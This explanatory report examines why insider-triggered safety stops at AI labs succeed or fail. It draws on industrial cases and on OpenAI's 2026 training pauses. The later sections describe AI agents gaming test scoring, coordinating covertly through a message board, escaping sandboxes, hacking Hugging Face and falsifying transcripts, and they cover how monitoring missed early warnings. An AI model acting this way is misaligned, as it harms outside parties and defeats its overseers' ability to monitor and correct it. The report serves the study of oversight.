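# Why insider-triggered emergency interventions at AI labs succeed or backfire

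## What counts as an insider emergency intervention, and what counts as success

An insider emergency intervention at an AI lab is an act, outside the normal course of work, by someone inside the company who is trying to halt or change something they believe is dangerous. The insider may stop the work, report the danger over a manager's head, remove the person in charge, or quit in protest. Such acts have had very different results. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that by late Tuesday Altman had a deal to return, and that only one of the four directors who took part in the dismissal kept a seat. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted part of its training of new models for two weeks after some of its models had broken into another firm's systems. That halt held, and OpenAI tightened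 its security during it.

### How a frontier lab works

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its central activity is the training run, a very large computation, often weeks long, that turns data and feedback into a working model. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) explains a known fault of this method called reward hacking, in which the model finds a route to the reward that its trainers never intended, such as cheating on a test or taking a harmful action. Dangerous behaviour can therefore appear during a training run, long before any customer sees the model.

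Labs also use new models internally before selling them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) uses the term "internally deployed models" for those that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, testing other models or generating training data. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. So the public sees almost nothing of what happens in a lab before release, and even staff see only a small part.

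People still make the biggest decisions, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, final approval rests with senior figures such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. They work from a safety framework, the lab's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

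A board of directors oversees the executives and can dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business and whose mission was to build AI safely for everyone's benefit.

Insiders can have a lot to lose because staff usually hold equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that become theirs ("vest") over years of service. OpenAI once required departing employees to promise in writing not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity, a policy it has since removed, according to The Information. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group founded in Berlin that supports insiders at AI companies. A halt that frightens investors also costs colleagues who hold shares, and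 Nolan reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings.

### The four forms and their neighbours

In this report, an insider is an employee, contractor, executive or director with non-public knowledge of what a lab is doing. Former staff count if they act on what they learned there. Some legal definitions are narrower. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, extends its whistleblower protections to employees but not contractors. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that labs often hire contractors to test models for dangers.

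Stopping means halting the work itself. In some industries, every worker has a standing right to do this, known as stop-work authority. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs federal dams, defines it as any employee's ability to stop work at any time, without fear of reprisal, when they perceive an imminent safety risk that nobody has dealt with. The US rule for offshore oil and gas (reproduced by FindLaw) gives all personnel the same right and also lets them decline a task. A stand-down is a halt to operations across a whole unit or company while people find and fix a safety problem.

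Reporting means whistleblowing, which *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defined as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. Most scholars use this definition. That person can be inside the organisation, provided the complaint goes beyond the immediate supervisor. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to persuade someone who has it.

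A board that removes a chief executive has formal authority, the legal or written right to make that decision. It may still lack effective power, the ability to make the decision last against opposition, as OpenAI's directors found within days.

Withdrawing means quitting, or threatening to quit, in protest. Near and Miceli use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", complaining from within, and "exit", leaving. A protest resignation combines the two, since the person leaves and says why. Someone who leaves without saying why has not intervened in the sense used here, whatever their private reasons.

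Ordinary dissent is similar to an emergency intervention but doesn't count as one. Near and Miceli exclude mere suggestions for improving things that an organization's members dislike, and the same distinction works for labs. An engineer who argues in a meeting for more testing, loses, and goes back to work has dissented, but if the engineer then takes the matter to the board as a danger, that counts as an intervention.

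Leaking for advantage is harder to separate because motives mix and the company has an interest in disparaging them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee. In a sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of cases and a financial one in 27%, so some people had both. What the person disclosed, and to whom, is a more useful test than motive. Giving evidence of a danger to someone able to act on it counts as reporting even if the source also hoped for a reward, but passing product plans to a competitor does not.

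A routine release check happens on schedule, and the release waits for the result. If a model fails and the launch is delayed, the process has worked as intended. An emergency stop interrupts work already under way. The distinction is less clear when a lab writes the interruption into its rules, as OpenAI did in August 2026. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a pre-commitment, a rule fixed before the event that specifies what will trigger an action and who takes it. Agreeing in advance makes the pause easier to carry out, but it is still an emergency stop because it interrupts running work on suspicion of danger.

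A regulator's order differs from an insider intervention because it comes from outside the lab and carries legal force. The two are unlikely to be confused in California so far because, according to LawAI, the state office that receives incident reports lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. Elsewhere, an insider's report might well lead to an order, in which case the report would count as the intervention and the order as one of its effects.

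### Hard cases

OpenAI's 2026 halt is hard to fit within the definition because an outsider caught the problem and the company announced the halt as its own policy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raised the first public alarm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that it had detected an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the hack had caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

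OpenAI's pause still qualifies, because executives are insiders, pausing a training programme is not normal work, and the purpose was to reduce a danger. But it is weak evidence on whether someone below the top can stop a lab whose leaders want to carry on, because OpenAI was halting its own project after a public embarrassment. Anthropic's pause of several weeks, which Nolan describes, has the same weakness because it followed two incidents, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

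The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is policy advocacy rather than an insider emergency intervention, because its signatories did not halt anything or threaten to quit. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. It may still have had influence. Nolan reports that some in the industry credited it with the training pauses, though both companies also had recent incidents to react to.

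Some people have an insider's view but an outside employer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI in which independent assessors examined the risks of the labs' internal use of AI, a task that requires employee-like access. Delivering the agreed assessment is their normal work, but it makes sense to treat an assessor who takes an ignored assessment to a regulator as a whistleblower. The same goes for auditors on the payroll. Near and Miceli use the term more broadly, counting even a US Defense Department auditor whose job was to report overpricing, and who alleged a forced transfer after doing so. This report uses a narrower definition, under which an auditor's report becomes an emergency intervention only if it concerns a danger and the auditor presses it after superiors want it dropped.

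### Four measures of outcome

One obvious measure of success is whether the activity stopped, but often it stops only partly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some aspects of training; smaller-scale training continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold past the two weeks. A halt also needs a restart condition, meaning what someone must show before the work may resume. Without one, the halt tends to end when people lose patience.

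Whether the danger was real is a separate question. An intervention is a false alarm if the danger did not exist. A missed alarm is a real danger that insiders saw signs of but did not act on. Finding out whether a danger was real may take years, and a successful halt can make it impossible because no one can observe what the run would have done if it had continued.

The third measure is whether the people and channels able to intervene are still in place afterward. Near and Miceli model the organisation's response as two decisions, whether to halt the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it, and the organisation can do either without the other. Every case in Beri and Baker's sample was a successful report, yet between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. If a lab fixes a fault but fires the person who found it, it will probably learn of the next fault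 later than it otherwise would.

The last criterion is whether those affected accepted the decision as legitimate. Near and Miceli draw on the sociologist Max Weber's idea that authority rests on acceptance by an organisation's members and by society. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people will tolerate, so a correct decision can lack it.

An intervention backfires when it fails to reduce the danger and weakens the ability to intervene. An intervention that doesn't backfire can still do well on some of the four measures and badly on others. The table adds two cases from AIWI's collection. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, reported violent and harmful output from an AI image generator to management, and later to regulators and the public. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the safety team reportedly raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material. The table's last row is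 hypothetical.

| Case | Did the activity stop? | Was the danger real? | Did people and channels survive? | Did those affected accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | No: a deal for Altman's return came within five days | Unclear: the board gave no specific reasons | Mostly not: three of the four directors lost their seats | No: nearly all staff signed a letter against the board |
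| OpenAI pauses training, 2026 | In part | Yes: its models had breached outside systems | Yes: monitoring expanded | Largely, though some safety experts wanted more |
| Jones reports an image generator, 2024 | Microsoft changed the product | Probably | Yes: Jones stayed at Microsoft | The public was supportive; Microsoft's view is unclear |
| xAI's safety team raises concerns | No | Probably, if the accounts are accurate | Unclear | Apparently not: the company did not act |
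| A false alert under OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Yes | No | Yes | Probably: the rule was in place beforehand |

The xAI team was probably right, but its intervention failed. In the hypothetical row, the alarm is wrong but the intervention still works, because the teams pause, find nothing and restart after a delay. Rating each case with a single number hides this difference between being right and being effective. AIWI finds that all six of its named cases had some "company impact", but it counts public scrutiny as impact, and a company can face a lot of scrutiny without changing what it does.

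### How far the evidence reaches

There are few cases from AI labs. AIWI's search found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies, and by March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six named and 16 anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* notes that the 16 anonymous disclosures, all from a single year, outnumber all the named cases AIWI documented across nearly a decade. Eleven of the 16 concern just two companies, OpenAI and xAI. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on its accounts but did not contact the companies, so the accounts favor the whistleblowers' side.

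Company accounts lean the other way, and much of what is known about the August 2026 pause comes from OpenAI's own statement. The two firms' first accounts differed even on how the break-in happened. The Record noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset as the way in.

Secrecy limits the record further. Pistillo and colleagues found that labs' disclosures about what their internal agents do are voluntary and sporadic, and that each lab uses its own metrics. The Information reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter. SB 53 will help only a little, because it exempts incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and employees' reports from California's public records act, according to the text of the law available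 from Counsel Stack. The state's first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it will be anonymised and aggregated, which will make single interventions hard to identify.

Selection is probably the worst of these problems. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports and favours famous ones, because failed reports and unreported wrongdoing often never become public. They tried to compensate by recording the unsuccessful rounds that came before a success. At labs, both successes and failures can go unrecorded. No news story appears when a researcher persuades a manager to hold a run over a weekend, or when a manager dismisses a warning and no visible harm follows. The known cases are mostly those that became public fights or followed public accidents,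 so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they can show how a particular intervention lasted or was undone.

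## Stopping work: stand-downs and stop-work authority in other industries

Other industries have been stopping work for safety much longer than AI labs have, and some record how often they do it. Leaders order stand-downs, usually after something has gone wrong, while workers use stop-work authority on the spot, ideally before an accident. A stand-down needs one willing person at the top, but stop-work authority needs a worker who notices the danger and dares to act, as well as managers who don't simply restart the job.

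### Stand-downs in the US military

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore. WTKR's *US Navy plans 1-day operational pause following warship collisions* (2017) reported that it was the fourth accident in Asian waters that year. Within hours Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, ordered a one-day operational pause across the whole fleet, which each command could schedule within the next couple of weeks. According to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Swift to Fleet* (2017), Admiral Scott Swift wanted each command in the Pacific to devote a full workday to the pause, with everyone taking part, and told them to concentrate on the fundamentals of operating a ship.

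The Navy limited the pause to one day instead of setting a condition for restarting work. UPI (2017) reported that Pacific ships had to finish it by 28 August and that reviews of individual ships would follow as a second phase. Some work probably never stopped. In *Navy orders pause in operations, safety review*, Bryan Clark, a Navy veteran at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, expected top-priority missions such as missile defence to continue. Clark also pointed to a cause that a one-day pause could not remove: the fleet had shrunk since 2000 while demand for ships at sea had grown, and each ship was working 20% more.

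The pause produced information. Five weeks later Admiral Phil Davidson, who commanded US Fleet Forces, thanked crews for their "candid assessments" in a message that USNI News' *Document* (2017) reproduced. He asked them to think about best practice in the basics, in managing risk, and in planning, briefing and debriefing operations. By then the Navy was responding to two collisions that had killed 17 sailors.

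The Air Force did something similar in 2018, when its chief of staff ordered a one-day stand-down for all operations and maintenance staff. The U.S. Air Force (2021) told Congress that the stand-down's findings agreed with those of the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which reported in December 2020. This supports using stand-downs to find problems, since the Air Force had its findings two years before the Commission did.

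Whether stand-downs reduce accidents is much less clear. Marine Corps Times (2020) counts 198 deaths and 157 aircraft lost in military aviation from 2013 to 2018. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counts 224 deaths and 186 aircraft lost in fiscal years 2013 to 2020. Together, the totals imply 26 deaths and 29 aircraft lost after 2018. That is about 13 deaths a year, compared with 33 a year through 2018.

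The figures don't show that the stand-down caused that drop. They cover every service and aren't adjusted for hours flown. Leaders also tend to order stand-downs after a bad period, which is usually followed by a better one whatever anybody does. The Commission's leaders didn't treat the problem as solved, and cited the same 26 deaths as a reason to hurry in the Air Force Safety Center's *Air Safety Panel Recommends Flight Hour Increase, Emphasis on Maintenance, Steady Funding*.

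So these figures don't measure the effect on accident rates, but the causes the Commission named suggest it was probably small: pilots flew too little, spare parts ran short, units were too busy, and administrative chores distracted people. A day of discussion can reveal such problems, but fixing them takes money and years.

### The andon cord

Toyota's andon cord is probably the most famous worker-triggered stop, and people often describe it wrongly. The cord is a rope beside the assembly line, connected to a signboard (the andon). Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) describes the sequence from Toyota's own booklet. A worker who notices a problem pulls the rope, and a lamp shows which station needs help. A supervisor hurries over to help fix the fault while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if it reaches a fixed position, the end of one complete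 work cycle, before the fault is fixed.

The supervisor therefore has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds between the pull and the stop, according to a second post on Lean Blog (2026), which draws on Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. The delay also means that all the stations stop in step. Even Toyota UK Magazine blurred the distinction between calling for help and stopping the line. A reader's comment there in 2021 pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant describes the cord as an alert system.

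Workers pull the cord often because most pulls cause almost no disruption. A news report quoted by Lean Blog (2007) gave a figure of 2,000 pulls a week at the Kentucky plant, compared with two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Gemba Academy, a training company, took a much higher figure from Toyota's virtual tour, 5,000 pulls a day at a plant building 2,000 vehicles a day. It isn't obvious why the two Toyota figures differ more than tenfold, but both are far higher than Ford's.

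The news report blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. That is plausible, but comparing two plants can't establish it. Pulls also include requests for help, such as with missing parts, so counting them doesn't show how often either line stopped.

### Stopping the line in a hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle copied the idea for patient care. According to the Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, staff worried that stops would paralyse the hospital. Cathie Furman, a senior vice president, recalled a fear "that we would never get the line started again". Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, insisted on allowing stops anyway, but made an important change to the factory version by requiring an executive, rather than the nearest supervisor, to respond. He asked the executive committee to promise to drop what they were doing when a call came in.

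Staff call these reports patient safety alerts. Any employee can raise one by phone or online when a patient has been harmed or might be. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes employees' duty to halt the activity and report it immediately, which leads to an investigation.

The hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014, according to the Virginia Mason Institute's *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety*. By the end of that year it was averaging 879 alerts a month, and managers wanted to raise that to 1,000.

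The effect on patients is harder to judge. The Virginia Mason Institute's *Is It Possible to Fix Broken Systems and Processes?* credits the system with "dramatic increases in safety reporting and staff engagement", but the institute is affiliated with the hospital and teaches its methods to others. More reports could mean that staff are more willing to speak up, that more is going wrong, or that staff now report smaller problems. The hospital did handle tens of thousands of alerts without coming to a standstill, so the original fear was wrong.

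PeaceHealth, another hospital group in the US northwest, started a similar scheme called Safety STOP in January 2018. It has trained nearly 100 staff as responders, who take turns on call alongside their normal jobs. One of them got a call just after three on a Sunday morning, during his first weekend on duty. Both groups put most of their effort into guaranteeing that someone senior or trained will answer, and a right to stop work isn't worth much without that.

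### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. All three had stop-work policies. Every witness who testified to the official inquiry knew about stop-work authority, yet nobody used it that day, according to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, then the US offshore regulator. The report lists the failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the blowout.

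The best chance to stop came during a negative pressure test. In this test, the crew replaces heavy drilling fluid with lighter seawater, so that less weight holds back the oil and gas, and checks whether the cement at the bottom of the well keeps them out. Two pipes leading into the well should have shown the same pressure, but they didn't. The crew discussed this and tested again using one of the pipes. After watching that pipe for 30 minutes and seeing no flow, they attributed the mismatch to a "bladder effect", which later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m. they decided the well had passed, but the cement had failed. BP's later investigation suggested that leftover material the crew had pumped into the well might have plugged the pipe they were watching. The crew noticed that the well was flowing at 9:42 p.m., minutes before the blowout.

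BOEMRE's account of why nobody stopped is slightly inconsistent. BOEMRE blames the crew for carrying on after several warnings, but it also found no evidence that they knew of the anomalies on 19 and 20 April. The second finding matters more here, because people can't use a right to stop work if they believe the work is going well. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the crew's only instruction for judging it was to watch for flow. A month earlier, Lloyd's Register had warned in an audit that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know".

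The crew also had reasons to expect the test to pass. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found strong signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. BP's night supervisor remembered about 50 earlier negative pressure tests, none of which had failed. Others on the rig found the bladder theory plausible, and someone thought they had seen the effect before. Shifts changed at 6 p.m., in the middle of the discussion, and the night supervisor later testified that he would probably have acted differently if he had known what the day supervisor knew.

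Deference may also have contributed, though the evidence is weaker. The Board relied on a general finding that people accept an explanation more readily when a recognised leader backs it and the alternative would be costly. It could not show that fatigue played a role, or that visiting executives, who spent about five minutes in the drillers' cabin, distracted anyone.

Stopping would have been costly. The rig had been due at its next well by 8 March and was already six weeks late, and BP had overspent its original budget for Macondo by more than $58 million. BOEMRE found that 12 of 13 BP staff evaluations included cost savings as a measure of performance. Transocean based 60% of the crew's bonuses on cost-related items and 20% on safety. On the day of the blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run before the crew installed a piece of equipment. John Guide, who led BP's wells team,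 replied, "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed." The run had nothing to do with the pressure test, but the reply shows why it is hard to argue for any precaution when people see its cost immediately and never see the accident it prevents.

BP had missed earlier chances. On 8 March, oil or gas flowed into the well for about 30 minutes before the crew noticed, and BP did not carry out the investigation its own rules required. A BP geologist who reviewed the underground conditions wrote that staff should be ready for "some false alarms and not be afraid of it". On 10 April, after an injury on the rig, Guide proposed a safety stand-down. Guide's manager agreed that two injuries and two dropped objects in two weeks were "worth a timeout", and Transocean's rig manager also agreed. BOEMRE found no evidence that the stand-down took place, apart from the usual daily safety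 meeting of a few minutes.

### The rules written afterwards

The US regulator responded by making stop-work authority compulsory offshore. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) objected that BP and Transocean already had the kind of programme that the new rule required. Its main complaint was that the US rule lets work resume once the person with "ultimate work authority", who is chosen by management, decides the danger has passed. The Board compared this with the rules in three other countries as of 2016.

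| Country | How a stop begins | Who decides that work can resume |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Any worker halts the task because of imminent danger | A person chosen by management |
| United Kingdom | Two or more safety representatives warn the installation manager, who must tell the regulator | The regulator, if it has prohibited the work |
| Norway | A safety representative halts the work | The labour inspectorate |
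| Australia | A safety representative warns a supervisor, or halts the work if no supervisor can be found | The regulator, after an inspection, if the two sides disagree |

The Board also thought that the US rule could trap workers, because it gives them both the authority and the responsibility to stop work. They may be criticized for the delay if they stop the job, or blamed for an accident if they don't. The Board worried that workers would respond by deliberately not noticing problems. Norway and the UK impose no such duty, and a Norwegian safety representative isn't liable for the company's losses from a stop. Virginia Mason does require its staff to raise alerts, apparently without this result, but alerts there are routine and an executive takes over.

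The Board also criticized the US rule for applying only when danger is imminent. An oil well depends on several barriers, and any one of them can fail before anyone is in immediate danger. The Board argued that losing a critical barrier should be enough to justify stopping work. The cement on Deepwater Horizon was such a barrier.

Fear of being fired is the simplest reason workers don't stop unsafe work. In 2012 an explosion killed several people on a Gulf of Mexico platform owned by Black Elk Energy. All 24 people aboard worked for contractors, and the regulator found that they had not stopped work because they feared losing their jobs. Contractors also made up 118 of the 126 people on Deepwater Horizon. After a 1999 fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in California, workers told the Chemical Safety Board that they had felt pressure not to stop work because stopping would affect production.

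### Why workers carry on

In a study of ordinary work, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) concluded from focus groups that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on the worker's willingness. Job security, experience, credibility and disagreement about the risk all mattered. Formal policies helped a little, because workers could point to them when they wanted to stop.

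For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed six repair crews at a water company, with one of the researchers riding along over three months. Single-person crews passed on at least part of almost half their jobs, and on more than half of the days observed, someone stopped a job. They did so because another crew had better tools or more people, because the shift was ending, or because the repair would cut off customers' water at dinner time. They didn't have to justify these decisions. One worker dismissed the company's "zero harm" slogan as a motto but added that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

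Written procedures had surprisingly little to do with crews' decisions to stop work. All but one of the crews thought their safety checklists contained at least one item that was impossible to meet, but they carried on because the next crew would face the same item with the same tools. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. Even then, the worker decided to stop without opening the checklist.

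The study defines stopping very broadly, including any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished, and many of these stops had little to do with danger. Still, it shows that crews abandoned their habit of stopping when a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free. Havinga and colleagues therefore recommend giving workers a better way to get the job done, and doubt that assertiveness training or more permission to stop would change much.

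The safety trainer Bertolet takes a more traditional view in an interview with SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers. He calls stop-work authority a last line of defence that people should use "sparingly". Workers hesitate to stop a job when they are new, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that it has always been done this way. Bertolet recommends protecting those who do stop from any negative consequences. His advice fits Toyota's practice if "sparingly" refers to full halts, because the company wants many calls for help and few stopped lines.

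### Do stops have to be frequent and cheap?

These cases give some support to the view that stop-work authority only works where stops are frequent, cause little disruption and go unpunished. Toyota, Virginia Mason and the water company meet all three conditions fairly well, and the offshore rigs met none. But frequency probably results largely from the other two conditions, since people stop work more often when they have less to lose by it. Frequency may also have a separate benefit, because people who answer alerts every week learn what real trouble looks like. A supervisor who has seen 50 tests pass and none fail has had no practice in recognising a failure.

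One objection is that a lab's most important stops are rare and expensive. Halting the largest training run is more like stopping an urgent job with no replacement crew than handing a leaking pipe to another crew, and even the water company's workers carried on with such urgent jobs. There is also little evidence that a habit of small stops prepares people for a big one. Nearly all of Toyota's pulls concern minor faults. The Navy's pause was a large stop, but senior leaders ordered it, and only after people had died.

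Toyota's design offers a partial answer because it separates the alarm from the halt. Raising the alarm causes little disruption, and work stops only if nobody resolves the problem in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts has the same structure, with a pause as the default when the time runs out. This works when responders can find the answer quickly. A team leader can check a loose bolt in seconds, but it may take weeks to establish whether a model has learned to deceive its testers, in which case the outcome depends mostly on the default.

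The Norwegian rule doesn't depend on stops being cheap. The company loses just as much money when drilling halts, but the person who called the halt isn't liable for the loss, and managers can't end the halt on their own. A lab could already promise its staff the same immunity. Finding an outsider to decide whether work can restart would be harder, since California's office for AI incident reports lacks clear powers to do so.

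## Stopping training: OpenAI's pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models twice in 2026, in the summer and again in September. Management made both decisions, and there is no sign that anyone fought to reverse them. The delay before the first halt is harder to explain. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent getting around its restrictions, but OpenAI didn't fully stop the model that caused the worst problems until 25 July, after that model's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

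### The warning signs

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to limit what the agents can reach. One of its tests, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to see the model's full ability. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck often looked for ways to cheat.

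The trouble began earlier, during ordinary training runs, when an agent that was missing a file left a note on 12 May asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board, although the agents were supposed to be working alone. Over the next two months, OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in.

| Date noticed | What the agents had done | Who at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
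|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team | No halt |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | They advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Taken control of a shared software service and overloaded it | Security responders and their leaders | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
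| 19 July | Moved through OpenAI's own systems | Security staff, after an automatic alert | They stopped the ExploitGym runs |

### Why the early signs led to no halt

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The post mentions the team that had seen agents using the board in late May, but its timeline omits the 27 June alert. According to the technical report, the on-call responders had by then traced the scanning to ExploitGym and knew that its agents were using the shared service as a message board. Neither group's knowledge reached the leaders.

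The clearest missed alarm was on 27 June, when the responders had the most important facts but still advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. One likely explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking can look like the test going as planned. The crew of Deepwater Horizon made a similar mistake when they accepted an innocent explanation for a strange pressure reading.

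On 5 July the responders treated what they found as a security fault. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, rebuilt the service and told its manufacturer about the flaw. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. These repairs were sensible but dealt only with the software. Testing resumed on 7 July without anyone having to show that the agents would stay inside the sandbox, and shortly after midnight (UTC) that night agents were on the internet again.

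It is also unclear who could have ordered a stop. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a misbehaving model's work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that it hadn't settled this before. It also acknowledges that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked for a halt and was turned down, but it doesn't quote any of the responders.

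The delay may have made the model worse. The agents that got out on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and internet access were available. Training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and OpenAI's later review found that they probed off-limits systems more often as one training run went on. A halt in late May could therefore have changed what the model learned, though nobody can say by how much.

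### What Hugging Face caught and what OpenAI caught

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI says its own first pause came a week later.

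Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised the 19 July alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, before they had any reason to connect the runs with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and the two firms compared evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

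Insiders triggered a stop on their own evidence, but it covered only one test and came six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI ordered the larger halts once it knew that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI could no longer deal with the matter quietly. It might have ordered those halts even without the publicity, since its own staff had found the stolen credentials.

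Even then, the shutdown took days. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the family. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, which its responders evidently lacked in July.

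### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI invited them to investigate on its premises, at first for two days and eventually for six. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to help them read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

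Their main contribution was to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents did it mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could cheat. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reported that the tampering it observed had not affected the logs its monitors see. Both findings could be true, but the difference matters because responders who rely on monitoring to trigger a halt need records they can trust.

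The investigation reveals much less about who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI set the dates under review, and the agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues stated that it had cut nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that the report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again.

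The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had reasons to play them down, but it published the embarrassing advice of 27 June and conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### The summer pause

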